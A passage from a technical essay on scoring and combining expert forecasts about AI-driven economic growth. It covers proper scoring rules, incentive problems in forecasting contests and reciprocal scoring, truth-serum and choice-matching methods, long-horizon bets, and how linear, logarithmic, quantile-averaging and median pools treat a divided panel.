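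When a forecaster gives her 75% quantile, she is penalized 0.75 for each point by which the outcome exceeds her answer and 0.25 for each point by which it falls short. More generally, if x is her answer for the τ quantile, a slight increase in x reduces her penalty by τ per point if the outcome is above x and adds 1 − τ per point if it is below. These effects balance on average when she thinks the chance of an outcome below x is exactly τ, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the quantile she believes.

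But a score based on only three quantiles cannot give her credit for predicting the gap. The single-peaked lognormal curve in the discussion of answer formats has the same 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles as her forecast, so the two would have the same pinball loss whatever happened. Her total loss would be lower if growth were 8%, which she had all but ruled out, than if it were 20%, the centre of her forecast for a transformed world (4.8 versus 10.8).

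**Whole curves.** Two rules can score a complete distribution. The log score becomes −ln f(y), where f(y) is the density at the outcome. The CRPS is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where F is the cumulative curve and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this adds up the Brier scores for every possible yes-or-no question of the form "Will the outcome be at most x?" It is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles.

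The next table compares her forecast with the single normal curve that has the same mean and variance:

| Growth | CRPS, her forecast | CRPS, normal curve | Log score, her forecast | Log score, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.28 | 3.27 |
| 7.4% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 8.47 | 3.07 |
| 20% | 9.3 | 8.3 | 3.51 | 4.15 |
| Average she expects | 4.3 | 4.9 | 2.45 | 3.57 |

Her own forecast has the better expected score under both rules. But if growth is 20%, the normal curve gets the better CRPS, even though its density there is only about half of hers. This is because more of its probability lies at middle values, which are closer to 20% than her main peak is.

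The two rules also differ in how heavily they penalize losing the gap. Under the CRPS, replacing her forecast with the normal curve worsens her score as much as keeping both peaks but giving the transformed world a probability of 51% instead of 30%. Under the log score, it worsens her score as much as lowering that probability to about 0.3%.

The log score suits forecasts by scenario because the score for the whole forecast is the sum of the score for the scenario and the score for the forecast within it. Suppose a forecaster gave the transformed world a 30% chance, and it comes about with growth of 20%. She scores −ln 0.3 = 1.20 for the scenario and 2.31 for her growth forecast within it, which add up to 3.51, the same as scoring her whole curve directly. Her growth forecast for the ordinary world can't be scored, because growth in that world is never observed.

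### Zeros and far tails

Under the log score, someone who gives the middle 0% receives an infinite penalty if the middle happens, and no number of good forecasts can bring her average back down. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) allows for such penalties in its general theory, so a rule can impose them and still be proper. They are a practical nuisance, though, because people use 0% loosely.

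A normal curve never reaches zero, but it can come close enough to cause the same problem. If growth were 20%, each of the seven people on the divided panel who are sure of the ordinary world would score 163, and each of the other three would score 2.3. The 163 mostly reflects how fast a normal curve falls that far from its centre, which few people have an opinion about.

As a precaution, forecasters can reserve 1% of their probability for surprises. If one of the seven spread that 1% evenly between −10% and 40% growth, the worst possible score in that range would be about 8.5. This would add only 0.01 to the score when the main forecast was right. It is better for forecasters to do this themselves than for organisers to adjust everyone's answers afterwards, because forecasters who expected the adjustment would have a reason to shift their reports the other way.

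Even a good scoring rule can be a poor test of forecasts about the most extreme outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that for any forecast there is another with a very different tail and almost the same expected score. A record of accurate forecasts is therefore weak evidence that someone's probabilities for extreme outcomes are accurate.

### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Propriety assumes that forecasters want the best average score, but many competitions reward only the top scorers. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled a forecaster who also wants to beat a rival, and found that she should typically push her probabilities towards zero or one.

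Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Two people forecast one event, and the better score wins a prize. The first believes the probability is 80%, and the second reports 90%. If the first reports her true belief, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. By her own estimate, reporting 95% instead raises her chance of winning to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

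Real competitors behave this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, told an interviewer that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games. He then submitted the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five, which won prizes. Witkowski and colleagues also mention the tournament that created the title of superforecaster, which came with a paid trip to a conference.

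Prizes that go only to the top scorer are especially bad for a forecaster whose beliefs have two peaks. Suppose she gives low, middling and high growth probabilities of 50%, 0% and 50%. One rival reports 90%, 0% and 10%, and another reports 10%, 0% and 90%. If she reports her beliefs honestly, one of the rivals will beat her whether growth turns out low or high. If she instead reports 95%, 0% and 5%, she has an even chance of winning by her own estimate. A panel of people who were all torn in this way could therefore look like two confident camps.

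Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which accuracy improves a forecaster's odds. With two people, each one's chance of winning is half of (1 + own score − rival's score), where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example above, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. Honesty improves her chance by only about one percentage point, and luck mostly decides the winner.

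A forecasting competition on many events can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, this method becomes almost certain to pick the most accurate forecaster. But forecasters are guaranteed to do best by reporting their true beliefs only if learning the outcome of one event wouldn't change their views of the others, a condition that questions about AI rarely meet.

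LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, whatever they answer, and also offers prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. In 2025 they had not published the full prize formula, but said they would normalise scores so that hard and easy questions count fairly.

Normalising scores can distort incentives. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's score against a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Subtracting the panel's average score is harmless in a large panel, but dividing by the spread of its scores may not be. In a panel where 90% of forecasters give an event a 5% chance and the rest give it 60%, Brier scores would be about twice as spread out if the event happened as if it didn't. Dividing by the spread would therefore roughly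 halve the relative penalty for error if the event happened, and a forecaster who believed the chance was 30% would get the best expected score by reporting 17%. Fixing the divisor before the outcome is known avoids the problem.

### What many questions can show

One outcome cannot show that a two-peaked forecast was right. Whether growth turns out to be 2%, as in an ordinary world, or 20%, as in a transformed one, the people who were sure of that world will score better than a forecaster who gave both a substantial chance. Wheatcroft makes the same point about football. A forecast that gives the home team a 100% chance of winning gets a perfect score if they win, even though a forecast of 90% may have been better.

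*Forecaster's Dilemma* warns against judging forecasters only on extreme events, for example by waiting for an upheaval and then checking who predicted it. Under that method, anyone who always predicts upheaval will look brilliant.

A fair test needs many questions, including the dull ones. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some quantity will cross a threshold in a suspected gap, and 30 do. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how to split an average score into three parts:

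average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events were. For the Brier score, four forecasters might do as follows:

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Average score |
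|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Always says 100% | 0.49 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% for 40 events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for 60 events, of which 6 happen | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The forecaster who always says 30% scores better than both camps over the whole set of questions, although on each question one of the camps scores better than she does. The last forecaster scores better still, by knowing something about which thresholds will be crossed.

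These scores test the weight on each peak. To test the gaps between peaks, we can count how many outcomes fall in them. Suppose a forecaster gives two-peaked forecasts for nine unrelated quantities, each with a 1% chance of landing in the gap, while a rival's one-peaked curves give the same ranges a 31% chance each. The probability that no outcome lands in a gap is 91% under her forecasts but only 3.5% under the rival's. Two outcomes in the gaps would count heavily against her.

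This works only if the nine quantities are unrelated. If growth, wages, energy use and research output all depend on whether AI transforms the economy, they may all change sharply or all barely change, and nine outcomes will provide little more evidence than one. Questions whose outcomes have different causes and closing dates are better, such as how fast AI spreads through separate industries. Even then, a good record shows that the forecaster tends to be right when she forecasts two peaks, which supports her growth forecast only indirectly.

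Many AI questions also won't have an answer for decades, so the organisers need a way to reward forecasters for them without waiting for the outcome.

### Choosing a rule

| Answer format | Rule | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes-or-no event | Brier score | It hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.01%; add the log score if that matters |
| Scenarios or bins | Log score, with 1% kept back for surprises, or Brier score | Add the RPS if the bins have an order and the size of a miss matters |
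| Probabilities at fixed thresholds | Turn them into bins, then as above | Adding up the Brier scores for the thresholds gives the RPS, which is lenient about a filled gap |
| Quartiles or other quantiles | Pinball loss | Three quantiles earn no credit for a gap |
| Whole curve | Log score, with the CRPS alongside | Score the curve that the forecaster drew, not one that an analyst fitted |
| Single number | Squared error for a mean, absolute error for a median | Tell people which one to give; neither can show two peaks |
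| Date of an event that may never happen | Brier score for whether it happens, then pinball loss for the date if it does | A missed deadline settles only the first part |

Waghmare and Ziegel report that Metaculus uses the log score, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Whichever scoring rule they choose, organisers should announce it before anyone answers and make rewards proportional to scores instead of giving them all to a few winners. They should also publish the full forecasts, so that anyone who doubts a ranking can check whether it holds under another rule.

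## Rewarding honest forecasts when the outcome is far off

Proper scoring rules can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, and for many questions about AI that will take decades. Few of today's forecasters will be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting growth in the 2090s, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting human extinction.

A promise to pay later can also distort what people say. Suppose the growth forecaster gives the transformed world a probability q, and the organisers will pay her at the end of the decade according to her Brier score. If AI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar may be worth only a fraction w of what it would be worth to her in an ordinary economy. The report that maximises the expected value of her payment is then

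p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If q is 30% and a dollar is worth a fifth as much in the transformed world (w = 0.2), her best report is 8%. If the event is extinction, w is zero and her best report is 0%, whatever she believes. Organisers therefore need to pay forecasters soon, usually based on how their answers compare with other people's.

### Predicting other forecasters

In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two separate groups. Each person predicts the median of the other group's forecasts and earns more the closer she gets. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as both groups have answered.

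Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that someone who expects the other group to work carefully should do the same, because her own conclusion is her best guess at theirs. But forecasters could also settle on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century might all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who alone changed their answer would lose the prize. Everyone will work hard if at least one person always does, the others know this, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption fails on a panel split into camps.

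In the first experiment, in June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third entered a plain lottery. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery.

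Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes when the researchers scored all five quantiles people gave (−0.51 against −0.61). That measure is a poor test of whole distributions because it adds up each quantile's squared distance from the outcome, so people can score better by squeezing their quantiles together.

In the second experiment, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID. They ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the prizes rewarded agreement, which didn't guarantee accuracy. The median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the actual number had reached almost 317,000 by late September. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, and they estimated the average difference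 at 15%.

### What happens to a minority of three

Suppose organisers use reciprocal scoring on the divided panel, where seven people are sure of growth near 2% and three are sure of growth near 20%. The other group has the same split, so its median is 2%. A high forecaster who reports 20% misses that median by 18 points, while one who reports 2% earns the full prize. If all three report 2% to win the prize, it will look as if all ten people expect ordinary growth.

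Most people also care about being right. Karger and colleagues allow for this in their model by giving weight α to closeness to the truth and weight π to closeness to the other forecasters. The best report is then

(α × own belief + π × expected target) / (α + π)

A high forecaster who cares equally about both would report 11, in the middle of the gap, where nobody expects growth to be. If the target were the other group's mean, and that group answered honestly, the target would be 7.4. All ten forecasters would then earn most by reporting 7.4, which none of them believes.

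In the model, forecasters report honestly because each has her own unbiased evidence and no other reason to expect a particular answer, so she expects the others' average to match her own belief. But a forecaster who has spent months arguing with a majority knows that the average will differ from her belief.

Karger and colleagues also consider a forecaster who has found an obscure article and fears that the other group has missed it. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so she can safely use what she knows. This reasoning doesn't help a minority whose arguments the majority has already read and rejected.

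Reciprocal scoring does no such harm to the unanimous panel, whose members all give the transformed world a 30% chance. Each member expects the others to share her forecast, so her honest quantiles earn the full prize. The method can therefore preserve two peaks within each person's forecast while erasing a split between two camps of forecasters. Karger and colleagues see it as an advantage that reciprocal scoring can avoid two-peaked results, which they consider hard to interpret, but this is a serious fault when experts really are divided.

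### Keeping beliefs and predictions apart

A simple fix is to ask people what they believe and what the other group's median will be, and to give prizes only for the second answer. The high forecasters can then give 20 as their belief and 2 as their prediction without losing anything. The prizes don't reward careful thought about forecasters' own beliefs, but the two questions require much of the same work. It is best to ask for the belief first, so that the prediction doesn't influence it.

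Organisers could instead score people within camps, comparing each high forecaster with other high forecasters. A high forecaster would then earn the most by reporting 20. But this can create camps where none existed. Suppose an undecided forecaster gives transformation a 30% chance and her 90% quantile is 21.7. If the organisers put her in the low camp, she earns the most by reporting 3.3 for that quantile, and the second peak of her distribution disappears from her reported forecast.

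In a better version, everyone predicts what each camp will forecast. Karger and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be good at predicting what each school would say. On the divided panel, a high forecaster would give her own belief (20), the low camp's median (2) and the high camp's median (20), and only her predictions of the two medians would affect her prize. So nobody would gain by hiding a minority view, and each side would have a reason to understand the other.

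### The Bayesian truth serum

These repairs leave the belief itself unrewarded. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards it directly. Each respondent chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each option. In the version that Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, someone who chooses option k scores

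ln(sₖ / gₖ) + Σ sⱼ ln(yⱼ / sⱼ)

where sₖ is the share of people who chose k, gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is her own prediction for option j. Higher is better. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and the first rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Forecasters can expect to score best by answering honestly if they treat their own view as evidence of what others think. Suppose the panel has to choose between growth below 10% ("low") and above it ("high"). The seven low forecasters each predict that 20% will choose "high", and the three high forecasters each predict 40%. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 25%, but 30% choose "high", so that answer gets 0.20 in the first part of the score, while "low" gets −0.05. The high forecasters are not penalized for being in the minority. A low forecaster has no reason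 to switch either, because she expects only 20% to choose "high", in which case "low" would get 0.06 and "high" −0.14.

The incentive to answer honestly disappears when everyone knows how the answers will split. If all ten people correctly predict that 30% will choose "high", both answers earn zero. A panel that publishes its results or debates for months therefore weakens the method. The method's guarantee of honesty also holds only for very large samples, so a panel of ten can illustrate the calculation but couldn't rely on the guarantee.

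The experimental evidence is mixed. Frank and colleagues asked about 3,850 people to toss coins in private and paid them one cent for every head they reported. Honest reports should have been about 50% tails, but the share was 43% without the truth serum and 47% with it. Participants knew that an algorithm was judging their honesty but not how it worked, so fear of detection may explain the improvement. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) tested the method on 877 people with questions about socially undesirable attitudes. They expected it to make people admit to more of these attitudes, but people admitted to fewer.

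### Choice matching

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, propose a method that is easier to explain. Respondents again choose an answer and predict everyone else's. Each person's payment is

λ × own prediction score + (1 − λ) × average prediction score of others who chose the same answer

where λ is between 0 and 1, and the prediction score comes from a strictly proper rule. By choosing an answer, a respondent also chooses whose predictions will affect her pay.

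Suppose the panel makes the same predictions as before. A high forecaster who answers honestly shares the scores of people who, like her, predicted that 40% would choose "high". If she pretends to be a low forecaster, she shares the scores of people who predicted 20%. Since she thinks 40% is right, she expects their Brier scores to be 0.08 worse (2 × 0.2²). A low forecaster expects the same loss if she pretends to be a high forecaster.

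This works if people's predictions are similar when they choose the same answer and different when they don't. Cvitanić and colleagues note that it can work even if everyone knows the exact split, because people leave themselves out when predicting the others. A low forecaster on the panel of ten sees three high forecasters among the other nine, while a high forecaster sees only two. But in that case the penalty for lying falls to about 0.025, before multiplying by 1 − λ.

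A respondent is rewarded only if at least one other respondent has chosen each option. There must therefore be fewer options than respondents, so growth forecasts have to be grouped into a few bins.

Two experiments compared choice matching with ordinary surveys of people's preferences, which are also hard to verify. Cerroni, Derbyshire and colleagues (2023), in *A Choice Matching Approach for Discrete Choice Analysis*, studied choices between ready meals and found that choice matching didn't make the answers more valid, though it could make the estimates more precise. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, asked people how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels in Warsaw. People named higher amounts under choice matching, which the researchers think may support the method. But Cerroni and colleagues had expected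 honesty to lower such amounts, because people often exaggerate what they would pay hypothetically.

Even if choice matching makes people honest, it gives them little reason to think hard about the future. Someone who sincerely reports a careless belief can earn as much as someone who spent a week on the question.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Someone who expects the world to end can bet on it by taking money now and agreeing to repay more if the world survives, since she couldn't collect winnings afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made this kind of bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still living on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030.

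This is in effect a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If the lender could safely earn a return of r a year elsewhere, he breaks even when the probability of doom is

1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

That is 35% if r is 2%, but 6% if r is 5%. The terms of the bet therefore reveal little about either person's beliefs unless we also know what else they could do with the money. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no financial reason to bet, and the money is useful to her only if she spends it before any catastrophe.

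Bets are even less informative about small risks over long periods. A 3% chance of extinction over 75 years would justify only about 0.04 percentage points of extra interest a year. Doubts about whether the borrower's heirs would repay the loan would affect the interest rate far more.

### Flat pay and prizes for reasoning

LEAP pays its experts a flat fee, which gives them no reason to hide a minority view but doesn't reward effort. In Karger and colleagues' first experiment, the lottery group spent a median of 37 minutes on the survey, compared with 44 minutes under reciprocal scoring.

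Prizes for good reasoning could encourage more effort. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the XPT tested bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. If seven members of a panel give low forecasts and three give high ones, a vote on persuasiveness would probably favour the majority's arguments, so it would be fairer to have each camp judge the other's arguments.

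### Later panels and stand-in questions

Organisers can also ask people to predict what a panel will believe later, when more evidence is available. For example, LEAP asks how panellists will describe AI progress in 2030.

The growth forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will be running month-long research projects unaided by 2030. That breakthrough would raise her probability of the transformed world from 30% to 60%, and its absence would lower it to 10%. The probability she expects to hold in 2030 is therefore 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, the same as her probability today. If she expects the later panel to start from her view and respond to the evidence as she would, a squared-error score rewards her for saying 30%. But if she expects a majority of the panel to ignore the breakthrough, she again has a reason to report the majority's view.

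Organisers could also ask forecasters to predict the breakthrough itself and score those forecasts in 2030 with an ordinary proper rule, which rewards honesty about the breakthrough. The long-run forecast still earns nothing, so organisers have to hope that people who forecast the breakthrough well also deserve trust on the long-run question. A stand-in question can help settle a dispute only if the camps give different answers to it. If both give the breakthrough a 50% chance, its outcome will favour neither side.

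Researchers don't yet know whether accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over several decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and two co-authors warn that good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT included questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050, partly so that researchers could measure how well short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy as the answers came in. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Even if short-run accuracy does predict long-run accuracy, that result gives little reason to trust one group's long-run forecasts over the other's.

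## Combining distributions without erasing a peak

After collecting a panel's forecasts, organisers usually want to combine them into a single distribution. The four common methods give similar results when the forecasts are similar, but very different results when the panel is split between two extreme outcomes.

The divided panel is a good test case. Seven of its ten members expect growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and three expect 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. In the formulas below, forecaster i has density fᵢ, quantile Qᵢ(τ) at level τ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one. Each member of this panel has a weight of 0.1.

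### Four methods

The *linear pool* averages the heights of the members' curves at every growth rate:

f(x) = Σ wᵢfᵢ(x)

Averaging their cumulative probabilities at every growth rate comes to the same thing.

*Quantile averaging* averages growth rates instead of probabilities:

Q(τ) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(τ)

The low forecasters' 10% quantile is 0.7 and the high forecasters' is 14.9, so the weighted average is 5.0. The analyst repeats this for other quantiles and draws a curve through the results. In *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts*, Busetti credits the idea to S. B. Vincent, who proposed it in 1912.

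The *logarithmic pool* raises the height of each curve to the power of its forecaster's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the product so that the area under it is one:

f(x) ∝ Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ

The last method takes the *median at each quantile*. For each quantile, the analyst sorts the members' answers and picks the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of members is even.

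| Method | Combined forecast | Chance of growth between 5% and 12% | Chance of growth above 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Peaks at 2 and 20 | 0.8% | 29% |
| Quantile averaging | One peak at 7.4, standard deviation 1.9 | 89% | 0.8% |
| Logarithmic pool | One peak at 2.5, standard deviation 1.2 | 1.6% | Almost 0% |
| Median at each quantile | One peak at 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

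No member of the panel gives more than a 2.3% probability to growth between 5% and 12%, yet quantile averaging gives that range 89%. A linear pool can't produce such a result, because the probability it gives to any range is an average of the members' probabilities and so never exceeds the highest of them.

All four methods leave the unanimous panel's forecast unchanged, with both its peaks. The methods differ only when the members do.

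### How the peaks disappear

Each quantile of a bell curve is its mean plus some multiple z of its standard deviation. At each level, the low forecasters answer 2 + z and the high ones 20 + 4z, with the same z. The weighted average is 0.7 × (2 + z) + 0.3 × (20 + 4z) = 7.4 + 1.9z, which gives the quantiles of another bell curve, with mean 7.4 and standard deviation 1.9.

Fakoor and colleagues set out the general result that if all the forecasters' curves have the same basic shape and differ only in position and width, the quantile average has that shape too, with their average position and width. This is useful when the shared shape is right. But if forecasters chose bell curves for convenience, quantile averaging will produce a bell curve however far apart their forecasts are.

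Quantile averaging can also create a new peak. In the panel where everyone considers both worlds possible, five people give the transformed world a 10% chance and five give it 50%. At the 70% level, the first group's quantile is 2.8% growth, in the ordinary world, and the second group's is 19.0%, in the transformed one, so the average is 10.9%. Every level from 50% to 90% combines the two worlds in this way, which gives the combined forecast a third peak, centred near 11% and holding about 40% of the probability. The combined forecast gives a 29% chance to growth between 5% and 12%, a range to which no member gives more than about 1.2%.

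The logarithmic pool loses the high peak for a different reason. A product is tiny if any of its factors is tiny, so a growth rate needs some support from everyone to keep a place in the combined forecast. The low forecasters give growth of 20% such a small density that the high forecasters' support can't make up for it. For bell curves with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, the pool is a bell curve with

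1/σ² = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ²

μ = σ² × Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ²

The logarithmic pool therefore gives more weight to narrow forecasts. The high camp has 30% of the members but only 2.6% of the influence on the mean, because its members' curves are four times as wide as the other camp's. If both camps had a standard deviation of 1, the pool would be centred on 7.4, in the gap between the camps.

The median follows the majority. At almost every probability level the seven low answers come first, so the middle two are both low. The high forecasters could raise their forecasts from 20% to 200% without changing the result. The minority's peak would also disappear if the panel split six to four. If it split five to five, the result would depend on how the analyst takes the medians. Medians of the growth rates at each probability level give a bell curve centred on 11%, while medians of the cumulative probabilities at each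 growth rate give a mixture with both peaks. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, prove that the two approaches agree when the number of forecasters is odd.

### The case for a narrower forecast

The linear pool can preserve peaks that other methods erase, but statisticians have good reasons to distrust it because the combined distribution tends to be too wide.

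Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster has seen the first number, a, and another has seen the second, b. The first forecaster's best forecast is a bell curve centred on a with variance 1, and the second's is the same curve centred on b. Both are calibrated, meaning that over many such questions, outcomes fall in each part of their forecasts as often as the forecasters predicted.

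The linear pool's mean is halfway between a and b, and its variance averages 1.5. But the average squared distance between that mean and the outcome is only 0.5, so the pool's variance is three times as large as it should be. Quantile averaging gives the same mean with a variance of 1, which is closer but still too large. If the two forecasters told each other their numbers, they would know the outcome exactly.

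Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that this happens with any set of calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree, extending their 2010 result about yes-or-no events. The proof uses the cumulative probability that a forecaster gave to each question's outcome. If she is calibrated, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pool's number for each question is a weighted average of the members' numbers, and averaging numbers that aren't perfectly correlated reduces their spread. The pool's numbers therefore bunch in the middle, so outcomes fall near the centre of its forecast too often.

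Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, calculates how underconfident the linear pool is. If the pool's members judge their own accuracy correctly on average, the pooled distribution implies a worse score than the pool gets, and the difference is twice the members' average disagreement. Krüger also shows that quantile averaging reduces this underconfidence but doesn't produce fully calibrated forecasts either.

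Some of the evidence on accuracy also favours the narrower methods. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), by Lichtendahl and colleagues, compared quantile averaging with the linear pool, using forecasts of growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. Busetti also found quantile averaging more accurate for quarterly growth and inflation. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, by Hora and colleagues, shows that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when experts are independent and well calibrated.

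Later tests are less favourable to quantile averaging. Taylor and Meng compared it with the linear pool on several sets of real forecasts, using the CRPS or a close approximation. The table shows how much better or worse quantile averaging did:

| What people or models were forecasting | Quantile averaging compared with the linear pool |
|---|---|
| US COVID deaths, national | 5.5% better |
| US COVID deaths, average over the nation and its states | 5.0% worse |
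| US inflation | 1.4% better |
| US growth | 0.2% worse |
| Euro-area growth | 1.3% worse |
| Euro-area inflation | 1.6% worse |
| Euro-area unemployment | 2.9% worse |
| Electricity prices, combining three models | 1.4% worse |

The US figures come from the same survey that Lichtendahl and colleagues used, extended to 2023. The advantage for growth no longer appears in the extended data. The median did better on the COVID forecasts, beating the linear pool by 1.9% on average.

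### Forecasts that differ by a shift

These results come mostly from forecasts of familiar quantities over short periods. The COVID teams predicted deaths one to four weeks ahead. The economists forecast growth and inflation for a year already under way. Gneiting and Ranjan tested their methods on share prices and on temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. In such cases, people mostly agree about how the world works, and one person's curve lies a little to the left or right of another's.

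Averaging the positions of the curves then makes sense, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) recalls the classic example of Francis Galton, who collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition in 1906 and found that their average was remarkably close to the truth. An ox's weight can easily fall between two people's guesses, but in the growth example the panel's two camps agree that growth almost certainly won't fall between their forecasts.

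The theorem about the linear pool's width also matters less here, because it assumes that every member is calibrated. The low and high camps are both nearly certain, but they can't both be right. If they had the same dispute about many economies and 30% turned out transformed, both camps would often be badly wrong, while the linear pool would be calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan themselves suggest that the linear pool often succeeds in practice because its component forecasts are too narrow and widening them helps.

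Experts' judgements tend to have this fault. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, by Roger Cooke, examines 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles for uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was well calibrated. Combinations that weight experts by their past performance would fail the same test in only 3. These studies resemble AI panels more closely than weekly death counts do, because they rely on experts' judgement. But they don't test forecasts of whether a technology will transform the world, and no test of such forecasts with many known outcomes exists.

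### What the linear pool gains from disagreement

Krüger also found exactly how much the linear pool improves on its members. For any outcome y,

CRPS of the pool = Σ wᵢ × CRPS of member i − D

where D measures how far apart the members' cumulative curves are:

D = Σ wᵢwⱼ ∫ (Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x))² dx, added up over every pair of members

The identity holds because the CRPS adds up squared gaps. At each growth rate, the members' average squared gap equals the pool's squared gap plus the variance of the members' cumulative probabilities. Adding up those variances over all growth rates gives D. A similar identity holds for the Brier score and the RPS, but not for the log score.

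For the divided panel, D is 3.2. Lower scores are better, so the pool beats its average member by 3.2 points whatever growth turns out to be:

| Forecast | CRPS if growth is 2% | CRPS if growth is 20% | Average CRPS if the transformed world has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 4.9 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| Linear pool | 1.7 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| Quantile averaging | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.3 | 16.9 | 5.5 |
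| Median at each quantile | 0.2 | 17.4 | 5.6 |

The linear pool necessarily has the best average score in the last column, because that column assumes the pool's weights are right. The median scores better if growth is ordinary, because it matches the forecast of the camp that was right. Its average score is better than the linear pool's if the transformed world has less than about a 15% chance. Anyone who prefers the median for its accuracy must therefore believe that the majority's chance of being right is considerably higher than its share of the panel.

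Taylor and Meng prove that quantile averaging also scores at least as well as the average member under the CRPS, so the identity doesn't show that the linear pool is the best way to combine forecasts. But Krüger shows that the linear pool is closer on average to the members' forecasts than any other curve, as measured by the CRPS. Under the log score, the closest curve is either the linear or the logarithmic pool, depending on the direction in which one measures the distance.

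Krüger shows that equal weights are best if all members have the same expected score and every two members are equally far apart. The divided panel badly violates the second condition, because members of the same camp have identical forecasts and members of different camps are far apart. If everyone's expected score were the same, the identity implies that the best weights would make D as large as possible, which means giving each camp half the total weight, whatever its size. In practice nobody knows how the members will score on a question like this. But the 70% and 30% in the pool partly reflect whom the organisers invited, so it is worth checking how the curve changes under other weights.

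### Corrected pools

Several methods try to keep the linear pool's strengths while making it narrower. Not all of them preserve two peaks.

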